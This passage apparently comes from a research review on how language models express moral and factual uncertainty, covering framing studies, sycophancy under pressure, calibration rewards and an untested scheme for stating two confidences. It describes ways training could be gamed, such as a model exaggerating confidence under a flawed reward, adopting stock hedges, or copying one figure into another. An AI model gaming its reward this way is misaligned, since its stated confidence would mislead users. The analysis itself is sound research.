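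Some of this error was unavoidable because the prompt described the patients but didn't indicate whether the person deciding was prone to indecision. A simple decision tree fitted to the same data reached 64.40%, which suggests that Qwen-3-14B had learned most of what could be learned from the patient descriptions. Still, an assistant with this training would often be indecisive about choices that people find easy, because the models learned that people sometimes flip coins but learned much less about when they do.

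### The same facts and a different answer

Several recent experiments kept the facts of a dilemma the same and changed how they put the question.

Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas and asked whether they agreed with a proposal. Half of the basic test worded the proposal as "They should do it" and half as "They should not do it". Elkins and Chun counted disagreement with "should not" as endorsement of the action. Four small open models endorsed the action 24% of the time when the proposal used "should" and 77% when it used "should not". The rates were 25% and 34% for US commercial models, and 37% and 21% for Chinese ones.

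The small models disagreed with "should" 76% of the time and with "should not" 77% of the time, so they were mostly disagreeing with whatever they read rather than favoring the action. Two annotators read 198 of the responses, and they and the project lead found only one that treated the action as optional, a position that would make it consistent to reject both proposals. They also found that 38% of the apparent endorsements they read were not real, and that in 13% of all the responses the reasoning contradicted the decision. The models had to give their decision before their reasoning, which may have made such contradictions more common.

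Setting the temperature to 0 didn't make the answers less sensitive to wording, so random sampling was not the cause. A model can therefore give the same answer every time to each version of a question and still contradict itself between versions. Measuring only the spread over repeated answers would make that model look certain.

van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, used 2,939 everyday conflicts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They had another model rewrite each story, then asked four models who was at fault. Two reviewers checked 100 of the rewritten stories and agreed that all of them kept the central conflict.

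| What changed | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A persuasive remark, such as "everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| The narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| The model explains before it judges | 22.8% |
| The instructions move to the system prompt | 22.5% |
| The model answers freely, without set verdicts | 55.0% |

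Trivial edits made no more difference than asking again. Retelling the story from another point of view made about three times as much difference, but some of that may be reasonable, because the rewritten versions dropped the forum's own vocabulary and a model might fairly apply different norms outside the forum. The persuasive remarks also added some information, since other people's opinions can be evidence. The last figure is the least certain, because another model sorted the free-form answers into verdicts, and two people agreed on that sorting only 66% of the time.

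The free answers matter most for an assistant, since users rarely ask it to choose from a list. The models gave no verdict in 21.0% of free answers, compared with 2.0% or less under two of the structured formats. Models therefore appear decisive in moral tests partly because the tests require them to decide.

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva also counted words such as "clearly" and "perhaps", and found that explanations sounded slightly more confident when the story was in the third person. The daughter might get a firmer answer by asking about "a woman whose father has dementia" than by asking about herself, even though the moral question is the same.

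### Pressure and extra options

In *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, Kim and Flanigan (2026) compared how nine models respond to pressure on factual and moral questions. Before each question they placed a claim without supporting reasons, for instance that leading experts considered option A the only correct answer. The claim sometimes favoured the answer in the benchmark's key and sometimes a different one. All the pressure came within a single prompt, so it may work differently from a user arguing back after hearing the answer.

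On factual questions, the models corrected 40.2% of their wrong answers when the note was helpful and abandoned 31.8% of their right ones when it was misleading. On moral questions, they corrected 36.8% and abandoned 37.1%. Averaged over the models, the ratio of helpful to harmful changes was 1.58 for factual questions and 1.04 for moral ones. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can distinguish helpful pressure from misleading pressure on factual questions but not on moral ones.

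The moral ratio has a simpler explanation. Before any pressure, the models matched the moral answer key only 50.3% of the time, about as often as guessing would, so their answers were unrelated to the key. Helpful and misleading notes differed only in whether the answer they pushed the model away from was wrong or right according to the key. To the model, both were notes contradicting its answer, so a ratio close to 1 is expected. It could mean that the models had no moral views, but it could also mean that their views differed from the key or that the two-option format suited the questions badly.

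More worryingly, Kim and Flanigan found that misleading notes overturned 41.2% of the moral answers to which a model had given a probability above 0.9, compared with 19.3% of such factual answers. They call this analysis exploratory, and it covers only seven of the models. If this result holds up, a high probability on a moral answer is a poor sign that the model will keep it. *Direction-Flipped Influence Audits Reveal Hidden Structure in Moral Choices of LLMs* (2026) also found that a model's initial preference explained only a limited share of how its moral choices shifted under paired pressures in opposite directions.

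A prompt can also make a model appear uncertain. In *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave three models true-or-false logic questions, each with a definite answer, and then added "Unknown" as a third option. Accuracy fell by 19.8 percentage points on average, and the models chose "Unknown" 34.5% of the time. When Ling and colleagues replaced "Unknown" with a random word such as "Cerulean", the models chose it almost as often. One model's output described the word as "a placeholder for uncertainty".

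Ling and colleagues then removed the extra option and asked the models the avoided questions again. The models answered about 66% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. Yet when asked why they had abstained, they attributed it to the question at least 94.6% of the time and hardly ever to their own ability.

The abstentions did partly reflect difficulty, though. The models got about 79% of all the questions right without the extra option, so the ones they avoided were harder for them than average. The option seems to have turned mild doubt into a refusal to answer. Its effect seems to vary between tests, since it made little difference on ordinary four-option questions and the kidney models rarely chose the coin flip. Ling and colleagues didn't test moral questions, where "it depends" may be even easier to imitate.

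### Real doubt or no settled view

Unstable answers might show that a model is really unsure, or that it has no settled view and produces a new one to suit each prompt. Instability alone isn't enough to tell which, because the wording of a question can also sway someone who is really unsure, such as a person who finds the arguments for and against hiding the tablets equally strong.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, offers a way to look behind the unstable answers. He tested ten recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models on 20 dilemmas. To avoid yes-or-no questions, he first had the models rate how acceptable each of two courses of action was, in 24 differently worded forms. The difference between the two ratings gives a stance, θ, from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning that the model rates both courses equally. He then modelled the chance of choosing one course in a yes-or-no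 question as

*p* = σ((θ ± *m*) / *s*),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The term *m* is how far the framing pushes the model, in one direction or the other. A small *s* means that the model switches abruptly from one answer to the other around the point where it is evenly balanced, and a large *s* means that it switches gradually. The next table uses invented values, with *m* = 0.2 throughout.

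| Stance θ | *s* | Chance of choosing the course when the framing favours it | Chance when the framing is against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.1 | over 99% | over 99% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 60% | 40% |

The same framing effect makes no visible difference to the model's answer when its stance is strong, but reverses the answer when its stance is balanced. The model in the second row would sound confident to anyone who asked only once, even though it consistently rates the two courses equally. It would report its stance accurately by saying that the considerations are about even.

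Huang's results suggest that recent models have fairly stable leanings. A model's ratings varied by only 0.10 to 0.21 across equivalent forms, while the yes-or-no format shifted answers by up to about 0.9 on the same scale. In the most extreme case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 without extended reasoning had a strong bias toward the word "no" and toward the option printed last. When Huang let models state a decision in their own words and had another model classify it, the results agreed well with the ratings (median correlation 0.87).

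That counts against the idea that these models have no moral views, but it doesn't show that they have moral uncertainty. The dilemmas ranged from ones with a strong preference to ones with almost none, and a correlation over that whole range can be high even if the close cases are erratic. A stance of 0 could also mean either that the model is unsure which course is right or that it is quite sure both are equally acceptable. Smith distinguishes certitude from importance, and a rating of acceptability doesn't capture certitude.

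The Reddit study gives some evidence that models have real moral doubt. In all four models, the stories on which repeated answers varied most also tended to be those on which rewriting changed the verdict most often, with correlations from 0.23 to 0.49. Verdicts that nobody was at fault changed 54.0% of the time, while verdicts against the other party changed 8.9% of the time. So verdicts were least stable where blame is plausibly hard to assign. But a model with clear views about easy cases and none about hard ones would produce the same pattern.

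Using several measures on the same dilemmas would give better evidence. If a model is really unsure whether to hide the tablets, its ratings, free answers and stated doubt should all show a close balance, however the question is worded. A new argument that deceiving someone can respect his earlier wishes should also shift its answer, but a change from first to third person should not. If the model has no settled view, the measures should give conflicting results, and irrelevant changes should shift its answer about as much as good arguments do.

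The small open models that rejected both "should" and "should not" probably had no view to report. Recent frontier models probably have stable leanings on many dilemmas, and habits of answering that can hide those leanings. It is still unclear whether they are also unsure about close cases in a way that their answers could accurately express.

### Factual and moral doubt in the same answer

No published study appears to test whether a model can separate its factual doubt from its moral doubt within a single answer. Kim and Flanigan used both factual and moral questions but asked them separately. The trolley and kidney scenarios fixed the facts, so they mostly tested moral doubt.

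*Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models* (2026), the closest work, reports that 14 models could usually tell whether a case called for a standard of morality, prudence, etiquette, aesthetics or good reasoning. With examples in the prompt, their most probable answer matched the human annotators' label 81% to 92% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But the internal components that produced judgments of "good" or "bad" did not distinguish between the five standards.

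A model therefore has information about whether a question is moral, even if it doesn't use that information when judging. Recognizing moral questions would help an assistant, but it is far from enough to separate moral doubts from factual ones. The daughter's question is plainly moral, and an assistant could label it as moral while being unsure only about the medicine.

The two-by-two design that Theisen and Germar used on people would be a more direct test. Researchers could write four versions of the daughter's question, varying whether the evidence for the medicine is strong or weak and whether her father accepts or refuses the tablets. They would ask the model how unsure it is about the facts and, separately, how unsure it is about what is right. Weak evidence should mainly raise its reported factual uncertainty, and the father's refusal should mainly raise its reported moral uncertainty.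 People only partly separated the two, so the model's results would need to be compared with people's. Each version should also appear in several wordings, with the two questions in both orders. If both kinds of reported uncertainty rose together whenever the case looked difficult, the test would show only that the model can recognise a hard question.

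## Training a model to state the two kinds separately

Training might teach a model to separate its factual doubts from its moral ones. Researchers have developed training methods mostly for factual confidence, and most of these methods compare a model's answers with an answer key. Moral questions have no agreed key, so the more a method relies on one, the less it can help with them.

### First results

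Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to state its confidence in its answers to arithmetic problems. They sorted the problems into types, measured how often GPT-3 got each type right, and used that percentage as the confidence it should state. The labels were rough, so a correct answer such as "10 × 10 = 100" could get a low-confidence label because GPT-3 was bad at multiplying two-digit numbers. After training on addition and subtraction, the model had a Brier score of 0.22 on new problems with several correct answers, compared with 0.34 for always stating one fixed figure. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the fixed figure.

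In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) trained models to predict, before seeing any proposed answer, whether they would answer a question correctly. When a model was trained to do this on trivia, its predictions still helped identify the maths and coding questions it could answer, but its predicted probabilities were poorly calibrated on those tasks. The researchers also compared two models of similar ability that had been trained on different text. Each was slightly better at predicting its own successes than the other's, which suggests that each had learned something about its own abilities as well as which questions are hard.

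Both studies needed to know which answers were right.

### Adding a confidence penalty to the reward

Developers often train reasoning models with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then earns as much as a well-founded answer, and a confident error costs no more than an admission of ignorance. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had the model state a confidence *q* with each answer and subtracted the Brier score from the reward:

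R = *a* − (*q* − *a*)²,

where *a* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Suppose a model answers that a certain tablet is safe to crush, and answers of this kind are right 70% of the time.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.91 | −0.49 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.99 | −0.81 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

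If an answer has a chance *p* of being right and the model states that chance as *q*, the average reward simplifies to *p*² − (*q* − *p*)². For any given answer, the average reward is highest when *q* equals *p*. It is then *p*², which is larger for answers that are more likely to be right. Damani and colleagues prove that the model therefore maximizes its average reward by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its chance truthfully.

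The reward for correctness is essential. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence, while an answer with an honest 70% confidence would incur an average penalty of 0.21. A logarithmic penalty also favours honest confidence, but it has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for being right. An answer with an even chance of being right, given with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, less than the 0 for a deliberate error.

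Some newer reward functions don't guarantee that a model will state its confidence honestly. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) criticises two of them on this ground, including one that penalises the gap between confidence and a smoothed measure of accuracy. A simplified version without the smoothing shows the problem. If an answer has a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.42 for stating 70% confidence and 0.30 for stating 100%, so the model would learn to exaggerate its confidence.

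Damani and colleagues tested their reward on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, using questions from which they had sometimes removed the paragraphs needed to answer. They measured expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy after grouping answers of similar confidence. The gap was 0.37 with ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% with ordinary training and 62.1% with the new reward). Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyse its uncertainty before stating its confidence only reduced the gap to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

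The gains were smaller on six other sets of questions that the model hadn't trained on, where the gap was 0.21, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training. The model could still state high confidence in answers that contradicted each other. Later work has built on this reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) combines it with confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) compares a reward based on entropy with one based only on the Brier score, with no separate reward for correctness. The comparison uses trivia and questions that people had typed into a search engine.

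An assistant could learn the factual half of the daughter's question this way. Trials have shown whether many drugs prevent strokes, and a training set could include questions about those drugs. But the moral half has no value of *a* to put in the formula. If developers used a panel's majority verdict instead, the best *q* would be the probability that the majority says "permissible". A model could give that verdict a 99% probability while rating the moral arguments as evenly balanced, and the reward would train it to report 99%.

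The formula also has only one *q*, so if the answer key contained verdicts on whole dilemmas, that number would combine doubt about the medicine with doubt about the deception.

### Rewarding what a reader learns

*Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (Band, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a training method that scores a reader's forecasts, because readers may have to work out how likely something is from a paragraph without percentages. The model writes a paragraph on a topic, and a reader uses it to assign probabilities to the possible answers to a related question. The model's reward is the logarithm of the probability the reader gave to the correct answer.

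Suppose a doctor reads a model's note to decide whether a patient has condition A or condition B, and A is correct in 80% of such cases.

| Probability the note leads the doctor to give A | Average reward |
|---|---|
| 50% | −0.69 |
| 80% | −0.50 |
| 99% | −0.93 |

A note that leaves the doctor 80% sure of A gets the highest reward on average. An overconfident note gets a slightly higher reward when A is correct but a much lower one when it isn't. The logarithm doesn't encourage deliberate errors here, because the reward depends on how much probability the reader gives to the truth, and a misleading note would lower that probability.

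Training takes two stages. In the first, the base model writes many paragraphs on the same topic, and another model summarises them into one paragraph whose confidence statements reflect how often each claim appeared. If 90% of the paragraphs name the same musical group, the summary might say that this group is very probably the answer. The base model trains on these summaries to learn how to express confidence. In the second stage, it trains on the readers' forecasts. Using people at this stage would be slow and expensive, so Band and colleagues trained a substitute reader made of two models, one that lists the answers a paragraph suggests and one that assigns each a probability.

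Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B and compared it with versions of the same model trained only to be accurate. People who read its paragraphs made better calibrated forecasts, and their most likely answers were right at least as often. With simulated readers, the improvement carried over to science and biomedical questions. It also carried over to short biographies, in which the model wrote sentences such as "I am uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland." For the biographies, the researchers removed subjective claims before checking the rest against Wikipedia.

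That step requires questions whose answers can be checked later. A reader can forecast whether the father will have a stroke, or whether he will notice the taste of the tablet, but no later event will settle whether the deception is permissible. The method still has an advantage for mixed questions because it scores the effect of the whole answer. If a moral hedge made readers doubt that the medicine works, their factual forecasts would get worse and the reward would fall.

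### Matching words to the model's own confidence

Faithful expression means that a model's stated confidence matches its internal confidence, whether or not the answer is right. It requires no answer key, so it is the most promising approach for moral questions.

Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, proposed a way to measure how well a model's wording matches its internal confidence. They estimate confidence by asking a question 20 more times and counting how many new answers contradict the first. If eight do, confidence in the first answer is 1 − 8/20 = 0.6. They then estimate decisiveness, the probability a reader would give the claim based only on the model's wording. A flat statement scores about 1, and "probably" scores lower. Faithfulness is 1 minus the gap between the two, so when confidence is 0.6,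 a flat statement scores about 0.6 and one hedged to sound 60% likely scores 1.

Yona and colleagues compared models by averaging faithfulness over all levels of internal confidence. A model that always sounds certain gets 0.5 on this measure. The GPT and Gemini models of the time scored between 0.52 and 0.57 when simply asked factual questions, because they never hedged. When told to express uncertainty, the best reached 0.70, but most stayed below 0.6. The models hedged more, although often on answers they gave consistently.

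*Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (Eikema, Ilia and colleagues, 2025) trained models on their own answers, with hedges added to match how consistently the model gave each answer. The training was meant to change how the models expressed their answers without changing the answers themselves. *MetaFaith* (2025) tested prompts for the same purpose.

*Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (Liu, Caciularu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most recent of these methods. The model attaches a confidence figure to each sentence and gets a higher reward when the figures match how consistent its answers are. It also predicts what share of its figures will match. If it predicts 90% and only 60% do, the prediction scores 1 − (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.91 out of 1. Among answers whose figures match better than average,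 those with better predictions count for more in training. A second model then turns the figures into hedges suited to the reader and the task.

Liu and colleagues compared these methods on ten sets of questions, using a refined version of the 2024 measure that still runs from 0 to 1.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| *MetaFaith* prompt | 0.67 | 0.63 |
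| Eikema and colleagues' training | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, in figures | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Liu and colleagues' method, in words | 0.82 | 0.83 |

With the *MetaFaith* prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so two small models with the right training outscored two much larger ones, though the larger models were far more accurate. In this comparison, Eikema and colleagues' training cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55% to 38%, so it may sometimes change the answers.

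If a model answering the daughter's question expresses its uncertainty faithfully, "I'm 70% sure that hiding it is wrong" would mean that it reaches this verdict in about seven out of ten attempts. That reading doesn't require any view about whether moral truths exist. In *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) similarly argue that on factual questions a model may be unable to tell when it is wrong, but can in principle report how likely it is to give a conflicting answer.

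Moral questions still cause three difficulties. One is that a model's verdict can depend on the order of the options or on who tells the story, so the 20 repeated questions would have to vary in wording and order.

Another is that free answers to moral questions often contain no verdict. Suppose eight of 20 answers tell the daughter she may hide the tablets, four tell her she may not, and eight only list considerations. If the eight lists contradict neither verdict, the 2024 formula gives "she may" a confidence of 1 − 4/20 = 0.8, although only eight of the 12 answers that reach a verdict, or 0.67, say she may.

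Finally, a reward for faithfulness can change how confident a model is, as well as how it states its confidence. A model that always gave the same verdict with 100% confidence would be perfectly faithful. Liu and colleagues include correctness in their reward to preserve accuracy, which also discourages the model from settling on one wrong answer. On moral questions, the reward would have no correctness term or substitute for it, so training could make the model dogmatic.

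Yona, Geva and Matias also argue that a single confidence score isn't enough, because a model should say why it is unsure. They distinguish uncertainty caused by an unclear prompt, by missing knowledge, and by "ambiguity regarding the alignment behavior", which they label normative. This last kind seems to mean that the model is unsure how it is supposed to behave, which isn't quite the same as being unsure what is right. An assistant might know that its developers want it to discuss covert medication frankly and still be unsure whether the deception is right. Their paper calls for research on separating these sources but deliberately sets contested claims aside.

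### A prompt that asks for unknowns

Prompting takes fewer resources than training, and one recent prompt was designed for moral dilemmas. *Narration-of-Thought* (Cooper and Velásquez, 2026) instructs a model to write five sections in the first person. The model describes the person deciding, lists everyone with a stake in the decision, follows the consequences of each option at least two steps ahead, states what remains uncertain about each option's consequences, and finally decides.

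They tested the prompt on 100 everyday dilemmas with GPT-5.4-nano, Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They counted an answer as suppressing uncertainty if it contained no hedge and named no unknown. When the models were only told to think step by step, 50% to 72% of answers suppressed uncertainty, depending on the model. With the new prompt, 1% to 24% did. The share of answers that mentioned at most one affected party fell from 15–31% to about 1% or less.

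Telling a model to state its doubts seems to add more uncertainty to its answers than having it tell a story. The narrative prompt produced much longer answers, so Cooper and Velásquez also tried an ordinary prompt that asked for detailed reasoning and told the model to state its uncertainty before committing to an answer. With the ordinary prompt, none of Haiku's answers and 4% of Sonnet's suppressed uncertainty, compared with 20% to 25% of the two models' answers with the narrative prompt. GPT-5.4-nano did better with the narrative prompt, and both it and Sonnet named more unknowns with that prompt. In a separate test on Sonnet, removing the instruction about uncertainty almost eliminated the gain in hedges and unknowns, while removing any other section hardly affected it.

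The unknowns are probably mostly factual. The instruction is to say what is uncertain about each projected future, and a model can do that fully by discussing only what might happen. An improved version of the prompt, which another model wrote after reading batches of answers, lists a hidden intention, an unpredictable reaction, a missing fact and a long-run effect as examples, none of which is a moral doubt. An assistant following this prompt might warn the daughter that her father could taste the tablet and stop eating, then tell her, as if it were obvious, that the trick is justified.

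Cooper and Velásquez didn't sort the unknowns into factual and moral ones, so the proportion of each is unclear. Another automatically written prompt did tell the model to acknowledge uncertain "facts, values, or outcomes". No answers to that prompt suppressed uncertainty, but by then the same was true of the ordinary step-by-step prompt on the training dilemmas, possibly because the provider had updated the model. Sorting the unknowns in the existing answers would be a useful next study and would take little work.

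The count also doesn't show whether the model was uncertain about the unknowns it listed. If the prompt always asks for unknowns, the model will usually list some, even when it would give the same verdict every time.

### A scheme with two confidence statements

The following scheme combines the Brier reward for facts with faithful expression for values. It was devised for this reference and has not been tested.

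The assistant ends each answer with two statements, one giving its confidence in the factual claim the decision depends on and the other its confidence in the moral verdict if that claim is true. For the daughter, the statements might be "I'm about 80% sure the medicine prevents serious harm" and "If it does, I'm about 70% sure that you may hide it."

The moral statement has to be conditional on the facts. If the assistant gave its overall confidence that hiding the medicine is permissible, doubt about the medicine would lower that figure too, and both statements would include factual uncertainty.

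Training would take four steps.

1. Developers write dilemmas that each depend on one factual claim with a known answer. They choose the claim themselves, because a model that chose its own could pick something trivially true.
2. They write a second version of each dilemma that stipulates the claim as true. The model answers this version 20 times, in different wordings and with the options in both orders. The share of verdicts that agree with the one in its main answer is *m*, the measure of its moral confidence.
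3. The model answers the original dilemma and states its factual confidence *f* and its moral confidence *v*.
4. The reward is R = *a* − (*f* − *a*)² − (*v* − *m*)², where *a* is 1 if the model judged the factual claim correctly and 0 if not.

Suppose the model correctly judges that the medicine works and states 80% confidence. Suppose also that 14 of its 20 verdicts on the stipulated version agree that hiding the medicine is permissible, so *m* is 0.7. If it states 70% for the moral verdict, its reward is 1 − 0.04 − 0 = 0.96. If it states 95%, the reward falls to about 0.90. Only the factual part of the reward needs an answer key, because the moral part is calculated from the model's own verdicts.

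The model mustn't be able to raise its reward by making its verdicts more uniform. Developers could prevent this by measuring *m* on a copy of the model from before training. But the copy would gradually stop representing the model being trained, a problem that Yona, Geva and Matias describe for fixed examples of factual hedging. As a compromise, developers could remeasure *m* at intervals and stop training if verdicts on close cases were becoming unanimous.

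The data should cover all four combinations of strong or weak evidence with an easy or hard moral choice. A thousand dilemmas in four versions each, with 20 verdicts per version, would require 80,000 short answers from the model, which is affordable. Finding a thousand dilemmas that depend on a single checkable fact would be harder. Developers should also leave out questions with unclear wording, as Yona, Aharoni and Geva did, because the model could read them in different ways, and the resulting variation in verdicts would look like moral doubt.

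Some dilemmas don't fit a conditional statement. The daughter has to decide without knowing whether the medicine works, and she may want to know whether an 80% chance is enough to justify the trick, which the conditional statement doesn't address. Developers could stipulate the odds instead, as in "given an 80% chance that it prevents serious harm", but then the moral statement would apply only to those odds.

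#### Stock phrases

The model might learn to end every answer with the same sentence, such as "The facts are fairly clear, but reasonable people disagree about the values." If *m* were between 0.6 and 0.8 in all the training dilemmas, the penalty for always stating 70% would never exceed 0.01. The training set therefore needs many dilemmas on which the model's verdicts are unanimous. Varying the wording wouldn't help, since a second model can turn the same uninformative figure into a dozen different hedges.

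Fixed phrases can also contain bad advice. *Rule-Based Moral Principles for Explaining Uncertainty in Natural Language Generation* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) presents a system that labels uncertainty as low, medium or high and attaches a prepared explanation to each level. Despite the "moral principles" in its title, the paper mostly discusses factual uncertainty. At the highest level, the system recommends "consulting a qualified expert before taking action". A daughter who is unsure whether the medicine works should do that, but it isn't obvious which expert she should consult if she is unsure whether it is acceptable to deceive her father.

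#### Copying one statement into the other

In the example above, copying the factual 80% into the moral statement would add only 0.01 to the penalty, because the right figure was 70%. Training would hardly discourage it. If the right figure for each statement is instead either 95% or 55%, copying adds nothing when the two figures match and 0.16 when they differ. The average added penalty is then 0.016 if the figures match in nine dilemmas out of ten, and 0.08 if they match in half. This larger penalty is the main reason to include all four combinations in equal numbers.

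The two-by-two test for the daughter's question would reveal this copying, because the moral figure would change with the evidence about the medicine but not with her father's attitude.

#### Moral hedges that please raters

Developers may train the assistant on human ratings after it has learned to make the two statements. If raters dislike factual hedges but welcome moral ones, the assistant would drift towards overstating its factual confidence and understating its moral confidence. Comparing *v* with a fresh measurement of *m* would reveal the understated moral confidence. To prevent both errors, developers could hide the two statements from the raters, or train on the ratings first.

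#### Surface cues

Yona, Geva and Matias warn that a model may learn when to hedge from features of the prompt, such as the mention of something obscure, without drawing on its internal state. A model trained to state moral uncertainty might likewise express doubt whenever dementia or euthanasia comes up. The models fine-tuned in the kidney study similarly learned to flip coins, but often in the wrong cases. Developers could include questions about dementia that have an obvious answer, such as whether a carer may steal from her patient. They could also adapt Kadavath and colleagues' comparison by checking whether a model's statements of moral confidence predict its own consistency better than another model's. If they predict both equally well, the model has probably learned which dilemmas are generally controversial.

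Even if training avoided all these problems, *m* would measure only how consistently the model reaches a verdict. Earlier training may have made the model give the same verdict almost every time on questions that divide thoughtful people. Its answer to the daughter would then state 98% confidence. That statement would be faithful, but she would have no reason to think so much confidence was justified.

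## Scoring statements of moral uncertainty

An assistant that says it is 98% sure it is morally acceptable for a daughter to hide her father's medicine might be accurately reporting how consistently it gives that answer and still be far too confident. Researchers have no answer key for moral questions that would show this, so they have to score something else, such as how well the assistant agrees with people or whether its statements contradict each other.

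### Agreement with a panel

A panel of people is the obvious substitute for an answer key, but training a model to match the panel's verdicts would teach it to forecast opinion. Suppose 90% of a panel thinks it is permissible for the daughter to hide the medicine, and evaluators use the Brier score, where lower is better, to compare the model's stated confidence with the verdict of one randomly chosen member. A model that reports 0.9 scores 0.01 if that member approves and 0.81 if not, so its expected score is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09. A model that reports 0.5 scores 0.25 whichever member they pick. A model that finds the arguments evenly balanced would therefore get a better expected score by reporting 0.9 than by reporting 0.5.

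A forecast of opinion can be accurate even when the opinion is wrong. Gallup found that 4% of Americans approved of marriage between black and white people in 1958, and 94% did in 2021. A model scored against a 1958 panel would have done best by reporting 4% confidence that such marriages were acceptable, for an expected score of 0.04. Reporting 94% would have scored 0.85, close to the worst possible. A thoughtful person in 1958 might have given some weight to the majority view, but the score penalises any departure from the panel, however good the reasons.

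Even a cultural relativist should hesitate to use this score. If right and wrong depend on a culture's norms, and 90% of its members approve of hiding the medicine, she should be almost certain that hiding it is permissible there, not 90% sure.

The share of votes also doesn't show how sure the voters are. *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) separates how divided a group is from how confident each side sounds. If ten panellists are each 60% sure that the trick is permissible, all ten will vote for it, and the model scores best by reporting 100%. If nine are certain it is permissible and one is certain it isn't, the model scores best by reporting 90%. The model is therefore rewarded for reporting more confidence when the panellists are less sure. Asking panellists for their confidence instead of a vote would fix this, though it wouldn't have helped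 in 1958.

Statisticians can do better than counting votes by estimating how reliable each annotator is. *Beyond Human Judgment* (Skorski and Landowska, 2025) does this and gives each label a probability, using more than 250,000 annotations by nearly 700 people who marked which moral values, such as care or loyalty, appeared in tweets, news articles and Reddit comments. Suppose two annotators who are each right 90% of the time say that a post expresses care, and three who are each right 60% of the time say it doesn't. If both answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the post expresses care are (0.9 / 0.1)² × (0.4 / 0.6)³, or 24 to 1, even though most of the annotators said it doesn't.

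Skorski and Landowska present this as a way to capture inherent human disagreement, but the method assumes that each text has one true category, so it attributes disagreement to annotators' mistakes. A probability does seem better suited to a moral question than a flat verdict, but this one can be close to certain even when the annotators are deeply divided. Suppose 100 annotators, each right 60% of the time, split 60 to 40. The odds in favour of the majority's label are then 1.5²⁰, or more than 3,000 to 1. Yet if 40 people out of 100 objected to hiding the medicine, few would conclude that those 40 had misread the question.

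The same assumption affects the study's results. By its estimates, human annotators missed 52.7% of the moral content on average, while Claude Sonnet 4 and the other AI models missed 19.4%. The models were somewhat more likely to see moral content where there was none (16.1% against 10.1%). An independent expert who checked some of the disputed posts mostly sided with the AI. But annotators with a narrower idea of what counts as moral would also appear to miss a lot. The task was to detect moral language, which is much easier to settle than whether a deception is right.

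### Clear and contested cases

Evaluators could instead check that a model is more confident about clear cases than about contested ones. They would mix clear questions, such as whether a carer may steal from her patient, with contested ones, such as whether she may hide his medicine. They could then calculate the chance that the model is more confident about a randomly chosen clear case than about a randomly chosen contested one. Evaluators would have to list the contested cases but not decide them. They would still need verdicts on the clear cases, because otherwise a model that was sure stealing is fine would pass.

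Recent models seem able to recognise hard cases. In their study of Reddit conflicts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva also examined three models' written reasoning for signs that a model had reconsidered its first leaning. When one model showed these signs on a story, the others did too 85.2% of the time. The models agreed with one another on only 24.6% of the stories that prompted a lot of reconsidering, compared with 81.7% of those that prompted little.

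This standard depends only on the order of the confidence figures, so a model that stated 99% on every clear case and 98% on every contested one would get a perfect score. Controversy is also an imperfect guide to doubt, because people can argue for decades about a question on which one side has much better reasons. Evaluators can also be wrong about a case they consider clear, as evaluators in 1958 probably would have been about interracial marriage.

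### Coherence among credences

Some combinations of credences are faulty whatever the truth about ethics is. Suppose that in one conversation a model gives a 70% probability that hiding the medicine is permissible, and in another it gives a 50% probability that hiding it is wrong. Exactly one of these claims must be true, so the two figures should add up to 100%. Lowering each by ten points improves the total Brier score whichever claim is true.

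| Stated credences | Score if hiding it is permissible | Score if hiding it is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% permissible, 50% wrong | 0.09 + 0.25 = 0.34 | 0.49 + 0.25 = 0.74 |
| 60% permissible, 40% wrong | 0.16 + 0.16 = 0.32 | 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 |

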